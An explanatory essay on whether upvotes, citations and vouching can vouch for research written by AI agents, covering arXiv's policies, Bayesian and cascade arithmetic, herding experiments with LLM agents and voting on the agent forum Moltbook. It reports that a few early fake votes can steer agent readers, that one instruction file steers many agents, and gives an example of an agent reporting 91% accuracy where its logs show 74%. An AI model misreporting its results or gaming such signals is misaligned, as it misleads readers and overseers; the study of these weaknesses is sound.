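# Crowd endorsement as a check on research produced by AI agents

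## What an endorsement can tell a reader

An endorsement signal is a public mark that others approved of, used or cited a piece of work, such as an upvote on a forum, a star on a code repository, a citation or a reviewer's score. Readers rely on these marks because they cannot check most of what they read. A doctor who reads an unfamiliar statistical claim will look at which journal published it and who has cited it, but will seldom redo the analysis. This works as long as sound research receives endorsements more often than unsound research.

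Research agents have made that condition harder to meet. A research agent is an AI system that takes a topic, proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and writes a paper on the outcome, revising along the way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three off-the-shelf coding agents produce 117 computer science papers for about $9 each. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, built a dedicated system with 160 graphics processors that produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at a cost of about $1,120 each. Fifty-five volunteers then needed about three weeks to review 140 of them.

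AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI work that people cannot fully check themselves. One candidate method is to rely on other people's approval instead of checking the work, which is appealing because it takes the reader almost no effort. But agents can now vote and write reviews as well as papers, so the approval may come from the same kind of system that did the work.

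### Volume and vouching at arXiv

Monthly submissions to arXiv, the server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), a post on arXiv's blog. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026.

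arXiv does not peer-review papers, and for most of its history it relied on a social filter. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), its scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalled that the early users were professional researchers who risked their reputations with each posting. Paul Ginsparg, who built the server in 1991, described the filter to the ethnographer Singh (2025) as "career review". A moderator who knew the field, and often the authors, could skim an abstract and spot someone who had never engaged with the literature. Moderators used to get through ten to fifteen abstracts a day like this.

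Because of language models, a paper's appearance no longer indicates who could have written it. Singh recounts a hike on which Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the chatbot produced a professional-looking paper with figures and references, although he had given it no technical content. It also recommended registering with an institutional email address, because arXiv treated affiliation as a mark of credibility.

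That advice was accurate at the time. Until January 2026, a first-time submitter needed only an email address from a reputable institution (Jones, 2026). Since 21 January, a newcomer has needed an established arXiv author in the same field to vouch for them, though people who have already posted in that section are exempt. Singh had argued for such a change the previous October, on the grounds that alumni accounts, hospital affiliations and departmental mailing lists had made the address an unreliable credential, and that strangers were now learning from chatbots how to exploit it.

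On 1 October 2026 arXiv capped submissions at two per person per calendar month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris called the cap a stopgap to allow time to improve moderation and work out good practice for authors who use AI tools. Because the cap doesn't limit the number of submitters, total submissions can still rise, and they reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

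Avasthi (2026) also objects to the cap on principle, pointing out that rejected submissions count towards it and that arXiv has made the pace at which science enters the record depend on how much time its volunteers have. Avasthi argues that someone whose agents run analyses overnight can get from a question to a result in days, and that the result is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. The objection has some merit, because the cap rations moderators' attention without distinguishing a careful author with five good papers from a careless one with five bad papers. The vouching rule is at least an attempt to tell them apart, although it is based on the person rather than the paper.

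### What an endorser vouches for

An endorser may mean that a work is correct, important, or useful, or only that they noticed it. The endorsement usually looks the same in each case.

Correctness and importance coincide less often than an outsider might expect. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that in theoretical physics it may matter more to be interesting than to be correct. Many breakthrough papers were concept papers with flaws, and the ones that lasted were those whose flaws somebody later repaired. A physicist who recommended such a paper in its first month was right about its importance, but a reader who took the recommendation as a certificate of correctness would have been misled. Sigurðsson expects AI to produce many papers that are correct but that nobody cares about.

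A paper can be useful without being correct. A dataset can save a hundred other groups months of work even if the paper that introduced it is wrong about what the data show. Some endorsements record little beyond attention, since a researcher may cite a paper to refute it or upvote a post for its title. Citation and upvote counts also depend on how many people saw the work, so a mediocre paper on a front page can easily outscore a good one that nobody came across.

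Formal reviews are meant to keep these judgments separate, which an upvote button doesn't allow. Tang and colleagues, for instance, asked their reviewers to score soundness, presentation and contribution individually before interpreting an overall rating.

arXiv's own vouching rule fits none of the four meanings well. The person who vouches should know the newcomer or see the paper, and should make sure that it suits the subject area. arXiv does not expect them to read it in detail or to verify that it is correct. A reader who took the presence of a paper on arXiv as evidence that an expert had checked the argument would be mistaken, and would have been mistaken in 1995 too.

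### How far one endorsement moves the odds

Take correctness alone, and call a paper sound if its conclusions follow from its evidence. How much should an endorsement raise a reader's confidence that a paper is sound? The answer depends on two quantities. The base rate is the share of sound work among everything submitted, before anyone looks at a signal. The likelihood ratio is how much more often sound work receives an endorsement than unsound work does:

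likelihood ratio = P(endorsement | sound) ÷ P(endorsement | unsound)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them most simply when one writes probabilities as odds (a probability of 30% is odds of 30 to 70):

odds after the endorsement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the reader where they started. A ratio below 1 means that an endorsement should make the reader more suspicious.

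Suppose that 30% of papers are sound, and that endorsers approve 60% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Out of 1,000 papers, they would endorse 180 of the 300 sound ones and 140 of the 700 unsound ones. An endorsement would therefore raise the chance that a paper is sound from 30% to 56%, but a reader who trusted every endorsed paper would still be wrong about almost half of them. The table adds two more cases. All the percentages are invented for illustration.

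| Per 1,000 papers | Sound papers with an endorsement | Unsound papers with an endorsement | Chance that an endorsed paper is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 sound, 700 unsound | 180 (60%) | 140 (20%) | 56% |
| 50 sound, 950 unsound | 30 (60%) | 190 (20%) | 14% |
| 50 sound, 950 unsound, better polished | 30 (60%) | 380 (40%) | 7% |

In the middle row, the endorsers catch the same proportion of bad papers and pass the same proportion of good ones as before, so a test on a fixed set of papers would show no decline. Yet the chance that an endorsed paper is good has fallen from better than even to about one in seven, because only 5% of all papers are now good. This is the main reason that easily produced papers matter to readers who never choose to read one.

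In the bottom row, endorsers also approve more of the unsound papers, 40% of them, because these now have fluent prose, neat figures and a full reference list. The likelihood ratio therefore drops to 1.5, and the chance that an endorsed paper is sound drops to 7%. Ginsparg thinks the damage could go further. Reviewers half-consciously treat good prose as a sign of good work, and he told Singh that with language models "that signal could be inverted". If fluent writing became more common among unsound papers than among sound ones, the likelihood ratio for polish would fall below 1, and a reader who endorsed on style would steer others towards unsound papers.

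Real likelihood ratios can be this low. Zhang and colleagues ran an AI reviewer on 200 papers written for a machine-learning conference, and found that it accepted 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52% of those that the conference had rejected. That is a ratio of about 1.5. The conference accepts around 32% of submissions, so the AI reviewer's approval would raise the chance that a given submission is one of them from 32% to 41%. (The yardstick here is the conference's decision, which is itself an endorsement and may be wrong about soundness.)

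It is harder to say how far the base rate of sound papers has fallen. If arXiv's submissions had doubled since 2024 purely through unsound papers, a base rate of 30% would have dropped to 15%, and with a likelihood ratio of 3 an endorsed paper would be sound 35% of the time instead of 56%. But nobody has shown that unsound papers account for all the growth. Ginsparg's data suggest some decline among submissions: rejection rates at arXiv were low and steady for years and have climbed sharply since 2023, and most of the surge comes from new submitters. Avasthi's overnight analyses are evidence against a decline, since tools that speed up careless authors also speed up careful ones. Base rates must also differ a great deal between, for example, the papers in a strong department's reading group and those posted last night by unknown accounts, so the same upvote deserves different weight in each.

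### Why many endorsers can beat one, and when they cannot

A single weak endorsement changes the odds only slightly. People usually reply that readers tend to see several, such as forty upvotes or the approval of three reviewers, and that a crowd can be far more reliable than any of its members.

The classic result here is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Let an odd number n of voters each decide a yes-or-no question, each with the same probability p of being right, and let their errors be independent. The majority is right with probability

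P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. If p is above one half, P rises with n and approaches certainty. With p at 60%, three voters give a correct majority 65% of the time, eleven give one 75% of the time and a hundred and one about 98% of the time. The mechanism is plain enough: eleven voters reach a wrong verdict only if at least six of them err on the same paper, and unrelated errors rarely pile up like that.

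An endorsement from one such voter has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 (60% divided by 40%). A majority vote among eleven of them has a ratio of about 3, the same as the single endorser in the first example. With a hundred and one voters, the ratio is close to 50, enough to raise a paper's chance of being good from a base rate of 5% to about 70%. So a large crowd of mediocre judges could, in principle, be a useful check even when most papers are bad.

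The theorem's formula also implies that if p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 25% of the time. Ordinary readers might well be right less than half the time about an agent's paper whose flaw the prose does not reveal, and in that case adding readers would only add false confidence.

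Most endorsement counts also differ from the vote in Condorcet's theorem, where everyone votes on the same question and votes against are counted. People who read a paper and find it weak generally leave no record of that, so forty upvotes could mean forty out of fifty readers or out of ten thousand.

The assumption that most often fails, though, is that endorsers' errors are unrelated, so that a second endorsement adds information. When this holds, likelihood ratios multiply, so two endorsements with a ratio of 3 each have a joint ratio of 9 and take a paper from 5% to 32%. If the second endorser copies the first, the joint ratio stays at 3 and the paper stays at 14%, although the page shows two endorsements.

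Most crowds lie between these extremes, and a short calculation gives a sense of where. Suppose that each vote carries an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two voters have correlation r. The average of n votes then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m fully independent votes would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters to which the crowd is equivalent:

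m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For one hundred voters with a correlation of 0.2, m is 100/20.8, or about five. Adding more voters barely helps because m can never exceed 1/r, so even a thousand voters give an m of about five. Lowering the correlation helps much more, and at 0.05 the original hundred voters give an m of about seventeen.

Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If the correlated hundred do about that well, their verdict takes a paper from 5% to roughly 10%, where a hundred independent voters would have taken it to about 70%. (This is an approximation. The formula concerns the variance of an average, and the accuracy of a majority depends on the whole pattern of dependence between votes.)

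Endorsers' errors can become correlated when they copy each other, as in an information cascade, where each person follows earlier choices and ignores their own evidence. Endorsers who never communicate may still fall for the same misleading cue, such as a confident abstract. With AI voters, a thousand accounts that run on one model may also share its blind spots, and hiding the running vote count from them would not prevent this.

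### Four questions for any endorsement

The arithmetic suggests what to ask of any crowd, human or artificial, whose approval a reader might want to use.

Endorsers cannot screen out a flaw they cannot see. If an agent reports an accuracy of 91% but its log files contain 74%, a reviewer who has only the manuscript is as likely to approve the false number as a true one. The likelihood ratio for that defect is therefore 1, however expert the reviewer. Someone with access to the artifacts (the code, logs, data and raw results behind a paper) at least has a chance of catching the error.

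It matters whether endorsers judged independently. They may have seen earlier votes, relied on the same cues, or not been separate judges in effect. arXiv keeps each endorsement private between the endorser and arXiv's administrators, which removes one way for endorsers to copy each other. But it asks for only one positive endorsement, so there is no crowd whose errors could cancel out.

Endorsers have little reason to avoid approving unsound work if they lose nothing by being wrong. Someone who upvotes a paper from an anonymous account is in that position. An established author who vouches for a fraud on arXiv can lose the right to vouch again, and the early physicists in Sigurðsson's account risked their reputations. The reader's own stakes matter too. Relying on a paper is worthwhile on average only if the harm from an unsound one, divided by the gain from a sound one, is smaller than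 the odds that the paper is sound. If the chance that it is sound is 56%, those odds are about 1.3 to 1, so the harm can be slightly larger than the gain. At 7%, they are about 1 to 13, which may be good enough for choosing what to skim but is far too low for choosing a drug dose or deciding that an AI system is safe to release.

Calculating a likelihood ratio for endorsements requires a separate way of telling which papers were sound. Researchers have used conference decisions, replication attempts, audits of the underlying code and mechanical proof checks, some of which are much more trustworthy than others. Close agreement between upvotes and citations may not be evidence of soundness, because they may both simply reflect how much attention a paper received.

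## Popularity counts shown to human and AI readers

Most sites that collect endorsements also display them, so readers see how many upvotes a post has before deciding whether to add their own. When people take others' choices as evidence of what is good, psychologists call it social proof. This is reasonable as long as those other people judged for themselves, but a displayed count gives each of them a reason to rely on earlier votes instead.

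Researchers can't tell from an ordinary website how much popularity counts influence readers, because a post with many upvotes may just be a good post. To address this, they have run the same contest several times or assigned endorsements at random.

### The Music Lab

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called the Music Lab, which offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors. Visitors picked songs to hear, rated them from one to five stars and could then download them. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds", where each song also showed how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded it. All the counts started at zero and the visitors were alike, so differences between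 the worlds could only come from early chance events and people's reactions to them.

The researchers ran this experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world each time. The songs appeared in a grid in random order the first time, and in a list with the most downloaded at the top the second time. The researchers measured each song's quality by its share of downloads among visitors who saw no counts.

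In every world with counts, popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among visitors who saw no counts, and unpopular songs took a smaller share. Which songs were popular also varied from world to world. To measure this variation, the researchers took the difference in each song's share of downloads between two worlds and averaged it over all 28 pairs. Chance would produce some difference, so they compared the result with the difference between random halves of the group without counts, each about the size of one world. The difference between worlds was larger, and it grew when the list put popular songs first.

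The best songs still never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. This is partial popularity–quality decoupling, a weakening of the link between how much endorsement a work receives and how good it is. Someone who saw a song at the top of one world's chart could safely infer that it was not among the worst, but not that it would have topped another world's chart.

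*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), a sequel with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' displayed popularity, so that visitors saw the least downloaded songs as the most downloaded. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole, and songs with high appeal eventually recovered.

Some of the effect in the sorted list may have come from a song's position on the page rather than its count. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes later experiments that tried to separate the two. One team found that position mattered twice as much as social influence, and another, which ran its version in a supervised computer laboratory, found no evidence of social influence. The distinction hardly matters for a reader of a ranked forum, because the reader sees both the count and the position.

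### A random first upvote

*Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments on a working social news site, whose users did not know about the experiment. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the researchers gave 4,049 comments an upvote as soon as they appeared, gave 1,942 a downvote and left the other 95,290 alone. Because they chose the comments at random, the three groups were equally good on average.

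The first person to view a comment with an artificial upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first viewer of an untouched comment. Later users did not correct for the extra vote, and the final ratings of these comments were 25% higher on average. An artificial downvote had no lasting effect because it led some users to downvote and others to upvote, and the two reactions cancelled out.

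At least part of the upvote's effect was a change of opinion, not just more attention to a comment or more votes from people who like everything. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explained that the team tested these explanations by following the same users over time. The upvote brought in more voters, but the team found little sign that it brought in a different kind of voter, and the share of upvotes rose within groups of similar users.

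It is less clear how far this generalises. The LessWrong post *Meta: social influence bias and the karma system* pointed out that the site did not sort comments by score. The bias could well be worse on forums that do. The researchers detected herding under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, general news or "fun". Matthew Jackson, a Stanford economist, asked in MIT News whether the difference had to do with how subjective or emotional the topics are. If it does, technical research may be less prone to herding than politics.

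In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) then tested random votes on Reddit, which does rank by score. An upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but had no such effect on comments. The effect of downvotes persisted this time, lowering scores by 5% for posts and 37% for comments. Which kind of vote has more effect, and by how much, therefore seems to depend on the site, but in both experiments a single arbitrary vote could change the final score.

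The most encouraging result comes from *Culling the herd* (2016), a randomised experiment on a video-on-demand service. It tentatively suggests that ratings are less prone to herding when customers have enough outside information about a product's quality. Most people can find out whether a film is worth renting. Readers have much less outside information about a paper that an agent wrote overnight, since nobody has discussed it yet and a proper check may take days.

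### How careful readers can all follow a mistake

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that perfectly rational people can herd too, so these results are not necessarily due to laziness. In one example, a referee learns that another journal has already rejected the paper they are reviewing. A referee who knows their own judgment is fallible should lean towards rejection, and a third referee who hears of two rejections should lean further.

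In an example of their basic model, a paper is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Readers arrive one at a time, and each forms a private impression that is right 70% of the time. They can see whether earlier readers endorsed the paper, but not those readers' impressions. Each endorses the paper if it is more likely to be sound than not, and tosses a coin if the chances are equal.

The first reader has only their own impression to follow. The second reader can infer that impression from what the first reader did. They do the same if their own impression agrees, and toss a coin if it disagrees, because the two impressions cancel out. For a sound paper, the chance of two endorsements is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 59.5%. The other chances are calculated in the same way.

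| First two readers | If the paper is sound | If the paper is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Both endorse it | 59.5% | 19.5% |
| One endorses it | 21% | 21% |
| Neither endorses it | 19.5% | 59.5% |

Suppose both endorsed it and the third reader thinks it is bad. Two endorsements have a likelihood ratio of 59.5/19.5, or about 3.05, and the third reader's bad impression has a ratio of 30/70, or about 0.43. Their product is 1.31, so the paper is still more likely to be sound than not, and the third reader endorses it, just as they would have if they had thought it was good.

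The fourth reader knows this, and so learns nothing from the third endorsement. They are therefore in the same position as the third reader and also endorse the paper, as does everyone after them. This is called an information cascade. If the first two readers refuse to endorse the paper, everyone after them refuses too.

If the first two readers split, their decisions cancel out and the third reader starts afresh. The chance w that the readers eventually settle on the wrong answer is therefore

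w = 0.195 + 0.21w

which gives w = 0.195/0.79, or 24.7%. About a quarter of such populations end up endorsing an unsound paper or ignoring a sound one. It happens quickly, too: the chance that no cascade has begun after ten readers is 0.21⁵, or 0.04%.

By Condorcet's formula, a majority of eleven such readers, judging independently, would be right 92% of the time. In a cascade, the group is right 75% of the time however large it is, which is hardly better than one reader alone. A thousand endorsements in a cascade have the same likelihood ratio as the first two, about 3, compared with 2.3 for a single independent endorsement.

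The information disappears because later readers see decisions but not the impressions behind them. In a version of the model where everyone can see earlier impressions, a reader who goes along with the crowd still adds their doubts to the record, and enough doubts eventually change the crowd's behaviour. This supports publishing written reviews next to a vote count. Because cascades rest on so little evidence, a failed replication or one reader with much better information can reverse even a long-running one.

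Real crowds, however, sometimes recover without outside news. Van de Rijt's *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains that many people choose the popular option, but a substantial number choose what they think is best, and their dissent can give later people a reason to dissent too. The Music Lab's visitors behaved this way. In 15 of its 16 worlds with counts, downloads tracked the songs' quality more closely in the second half than in the first.

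### The Music Lab with AI agents

That last figure comes from *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026). They compared the Music Lab's data with a rerun in which 168,480 AI agents replaced the people. They used 13 language models, each in its own set of worlds, and gave every agent a persona with an age, a background and favourite genres. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. As in the original, some worlds showed no counts, some showed counts next to titles in random order, and some sorted the titles by count.

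Hashemi and colleagues measured herding by how much the songs' shares of recommendations changed once agents could see counts. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all songs of p × log(p/q), where p is a song's share with counts and q is its share without. On average, the divergence was about nine times as large for the models as for the human visitors when the titles were in random order, and about four times as large when they were sorted.

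Models varied widely around the average. With sorted titles, GPT-5 moved about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, moved more than eight times as far. Models that reason before they answer herded less, and so did models that score higher on a general capability index, which tended to herd less the higher they scored (a rank correlation of −0.85 with sorted titles). This suggests that some of the problem may shrink as models improve.

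However, the agents' crowds were worse than human ones at recovering from early mistakes. With sorted titles, recommendations matched independent appeal about as well, on average, in the second half of a run as in the first. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents also predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did. An early agent's mistake was therefore likely to stay in the chart, at least over the 720 agents in each world.

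The comparison with people is rough because the original visitors listened to music and could download as many songs as they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics and had to choose exactly four titles. Hashemi and colleagues say they would need to run a human experiment with the same design to attribute the difference to the agents themselves.

### A thousand agents and 114 economics papers

In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) applied the design to research papers instead of songs. Each of 1,000 agents received the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles published in 2025 by the *American Economic Review*, one of the most prestigious journals in economics. Each agent chose which papers it would read in full, and could pick any number or none. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and each started with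 no memory of the others.

Five communities of 100 agents chose papers without information about each other. In five more, agents chose in turn and saw how many earlier agents in their own community had picked each paper. Papers appeared in random order, with matching orders in the two conditions, so a paper's popularity did not affect its position.

| | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
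| Papers picked per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Papers picked at least once, across five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Papers picked at least once, average community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Gini coefficient of picks | 0.753 | 0.844 |
| Average number of papers that drew 80% of picks | 22.6 | 13.2 |

The Gini coefficient measures concentration, from 0 if every paper receives the same number of picks to nearly 1 if one paper receives them all. All five communities with counts had a higher coefficient than any of the five without. The communities with counts also differed more from each other. Shorter reading lists alone might produce both patterns. Chupilkin therefore randomly discarded picks until every community had the same total, and both differences remained.

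It is less certain why agents picked fewer papers. They may have become choosier after seeing that others had passed over a paper, or they may have copied the list length that seemed normal. The wording of the instructions may also have mattered, since only one group received an explanation of the counts. The first agent in each community saw only zeros, so comparing these agents isolates the effect of the wording. They picked two fewer papers on average in the condition with counts, but with only five communities per condition, the 95% confidence interval runs from seven fewer to three more. That is too wide to rule out that the wording alone caused the whole drop of three papers.

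A second experiment tested directly whether an arbitrary lead changes later choices. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling appeal, each picked by 10% to 70% of the independent agents, and set up ten pairs of new communities with ten agents each. In one community of each pair, a random half of the 20 papers started with five picks and all other papers started with none. In the other community, the two halves were swapped. Each of the 20 papers therefore appeared both with and without a head start, so differences in appeal could not affect the comparison.

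Agents picked a paper 60.00% of the time when it had the head start and 14.45% of the time when it did not. The gap of 45.55 percentage points (95% confidence interval 41.20 to 49.90) did not shrink as agents added their own picks. It was 43.4 points for the first five agents and 47.7 for the last five. The random upvote on the news site raised the chance of another upvote by about a third, while the five random picks here roughly quadrupled a paper's chance of being picked.

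The design does favour a large effect. At the start, only ten papers out of 114 had any picks at all, so they stood out far more than a paper with a lead of five would on a busy site. The papers without a head start also had to compete with papers that had one, and may have lost picks as a result. But the five picks contained no information about the papers, and agents had every abstract in front of them. An operator who wanted to steer such readers would need only a handful of fake votes, cast early. (Agents already vote on each other's posts on live forums, where nobody assigns the first votes at random.)

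Chupilkin also checked whether the agents' favourites matched those of human economists. The rank correlation between agents' picks and citations was 0.288 for agents not shown counts and 0.243 for agents shown them. For downloads, the correlations were close to zero, at 0.044 and 0.027. A count of agents' picks therefore cannot replace a count of what economists read. These correlations do not show that the agents chose badly, because the papers were at most 21 months old when the citations were collected, and citations are a doubtful measure of quality.

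The study did not measure whether the papers were right. Every paper had already passed review at a leading journal, so the agents had few bad ones to avoid, and they had only abstracts to judge by. A poor choice also had no consequences for them, because they never had to read the papers they picked. It is unknown whether other models would react as strongly as GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran at a low reasoning setting. The Music Lab rerun gives some reason to expect large differences between models.

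When Chupilkin ranked the 114 papers by total picks, the rankings with and without counts had a correlation of 0.953, which looks reassuring. The counts mostly sent agents towards papers they would have favoured anyway, and every agent in both conditions picked one particular paper. Someone who wants to know which abstracts appeal to this model could use either ranking. Shared favourites may even help a team of research agents that needs some common reading.

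But this correlation pools the picks of five communities, which averages out much of the luck in each one, and a visitor to a real site sees only one history. Within a single community where agents saw counts, a paper that was 10 percentage points ahead of its usual rate among the first ten agents stayed about 3 points ahead among the other ninety. Without counts, the lead almost disappeared. The papers at the extremes also raise the correlation, since some appealed to nearly every agent and 24 appealed to none of the 500 who chose independently. The papers in between were the ones whose popularity could rise or fall with the early picks, much like the middling songs in the Music Lab.

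The stable ranking also reflects one model's preferences. The 500 agents that saw no counts could not copy each other, but they were all runs of the same model and may still have overlooked the same things.

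## Votes among AI agents on Moltbook

Moltbook is a forum where AI agents write posts, comment on them and vote. Matt Schlicht modeled it on Reddit and launched it in late January 2026, and Meta later acquired it. Each upvote an agent receives raises its karma score by one, and each downvote lowers it by one. By 29 March 2026 the site reported 2.4 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026).

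Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks on its owner's computer. Once an owner has installed the Moltbook add-on, the agent regularly downloads a file called heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follows the steps in it, such as checking the feed and commenting on a post. Agents did this every few hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February. A second file, skill.md, describes what else agents can do on the site, including upvoting.

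Whoever edits heartbeat.md has unusual influence over the voters, because one change to the file alters the routine of every agent that follows it. The agents' votes may therefore share errors even if no agent looks at another's vote.

### Few upvotes and almost no downvotes

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 40 days of activity on Moltbook, from its launch to 9 March.

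| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number collected | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Total downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |

Downvotes on posts amounted to 0.6% of upvotes. On Reddit, 10% to 20% of votes are typically downvotes.

When votes are this rare, the lack of an upvote is very weak evidence that a comment is unsound. If 30% of comments were sound and agents upvoted only sound ones, they would still have left nine in ten sound comments without an upvote. A comment without one would therefore have a 28% chance of being sound.

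Zerhoudi and colleagues compared posts' upvotes with features of their text to find out whether the votes agents did cast reflected quality. The correlations were close to zero: 0.063 for word count, 0.056 for length in characters and 0.018 for whether a post contained a link. Only the number of comments correlated substantially with upvotes, at 0.317. The researchers suggest that posts with early upvotes appear higher in the feed, where they attract comments and then more upvotes. They conclude that the votes carry no signal.

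The text features don't support so strong a conclusion, because they are poor proxies for quality. A post's length doesn't show whether it is right, so even excellent judges might cast votes unrelated to word count. If upvotes had risen steeply with length, that might have been a reason to distrust them. Upvotes are also very unevenly spread, with a median of zero and a maximum of 7,858, and a few extreme posts can hide a real pattern in this kind of correlation. Longer posts were clearly more likely to draw a response, with 17% of posts of up to ten words drawing one, compared with 85% of posts of 500 words or more.

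The correlation with comments is also hard to interpret. A good post could attract both comments and upvotes without any help from the feed. But comments on Moltbook are weak evidence that an agent read the post. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, and an automatic classifier found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 65% of cases. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found in a larger dataset that upvotes grow more slowly than the size of the discussion, which is not how people behave. A long thread on Moltbook therefore overstates how much agents approve of the post.

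The closest thing to a test of quality concerns harmful content. Zerhoudi and colleagues used another automatic classifier to label posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious, and identified the ten authors who had produced the most harmful content. Those authors had received 368 upvotes for every downvote, compared with about 190 for the average author. Agents evidently did not use downvotes to punish such material. But this is only weak evidence about whether they could recognise a false claim, and nobody rated the posts for correctness.

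Some figures differ between parts of the paper. The Gini coefficient of karma is 0.966 or 0.935, the correlation between karma and activity is 0.050 or 0.089, and the share of agents that had stopped posting is 92.7% or 96.5%. These differences would not change the conclusions, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact values.

### Do agents vote only when instructed to?

Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the shortage of votes to the instruction files. In their account, agents follow the steps listed in heartbeat.md and ignore advice elsewhere. For most of the period, skill.md recommended upvoting good posts, but heartbeat.md did not list it as a step.

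They tested this with archived copies of the files, which showed six changes during the 40 days. The important change for voting came around 1 March, when a redesigned heartbeat.md included the instruction to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". The share of comments with at least one upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. The paper describes this as a 10.7% increase, which is correct in relative terms but is less than half a percentage point. The share of posts with an upvote fell from 62.5% to 60.9%.

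This evidence is weak, partly because it covers only four days after the change. The same redesign also discouraged agents from posting without a reason, and posts per day then fell by 48%, so any shift in voting could be due to the smaller number of posts. The newest posts had also had less time to collect votes, which might hide a larger increase.

By the paper's figures, more than 60% of posts were already receiving upvotes in the week before the redesign, so the claim that agents never upvoted until upvoting became an explicit step is wrong. The weaker claim that explicit steps make an action more common is more plausible.

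Other changes to the files are better evidence that instructions matter. On 8 February, Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. But a cap that the site enforces would have this effect on human users too. The sample posts in the instruction files all went to the "general" community, which ended up with 63% of all posts. On 14 February, a rule against promoting cryptocurrency there was added to skill.md, and the daily number of such posts fell by 83%. But most of that drop came from a fall in posting of every kind, since the share of posts about cryptocurrency only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%.

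It is also doubtful that many of the busiest accounts followed the file. Of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of the period, 99 acted at irregular intervals, often in bursts of several actions per second. One had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. A simple script would produce this pattern, unlike an agent that works through a checklist every half hour.

If the instruction account is even partly right, the low number of upvotes reflects Moltbook's files more than agents' ability to judge. An operator could presumably get many more votes by making voting compulsory, but those votes would not necessarily be better informed, because an agent can vote without checking anything.

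### Karma as a sign of trust

Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) view the same reputation system much more favourably in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*. They found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers, and interpret it as a sign that agents choose to follow others with a record of reliable contributions. The correlation between followers and number of posts was only 0.25, which they interpret as a filter against noise. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found a correlation of 0.001 between karma and followers.

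The two teams studied very different sets of agents. Zerhoudi's team had 108,490 profiles, many of them for agents that hardly anyone noticed (the median karma was 1). Ting's team wanted 10,000 posts but got 3,050 because of limits on Moltbook's data service. The density and average number of connections they report imply a network of only about 380 agents. A small sample of posts may well over-represent visible agents, among whom karma and followers could rise together.

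Five extreme accounts may also have pushed the larger study's correlation between karma and followers towards zero. Together they held 551,000 karma, although they averaged only ten posts each. Accounts this far from the average can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones in a correlation. If those five had few followers, the result would be close to zero even if karma and followers rose together for everyone else.

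The top account has 235,000 karma but only four posts. Even if all four had matched the most upvoted post in the dataset, they would have earned only about 31,000. The rest must have come from comments, from posts missing from the dataset or from something other than ordinary voting. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that such karma was allocated from outside.

Timing might also explain part of the disagreement. Until 25 February, Moltbook's files advised agents to follow others only rarely, but the advice then became more permissive. Ting's team wrote after Meta acquired the site, so they may have collected their data when following was more common.

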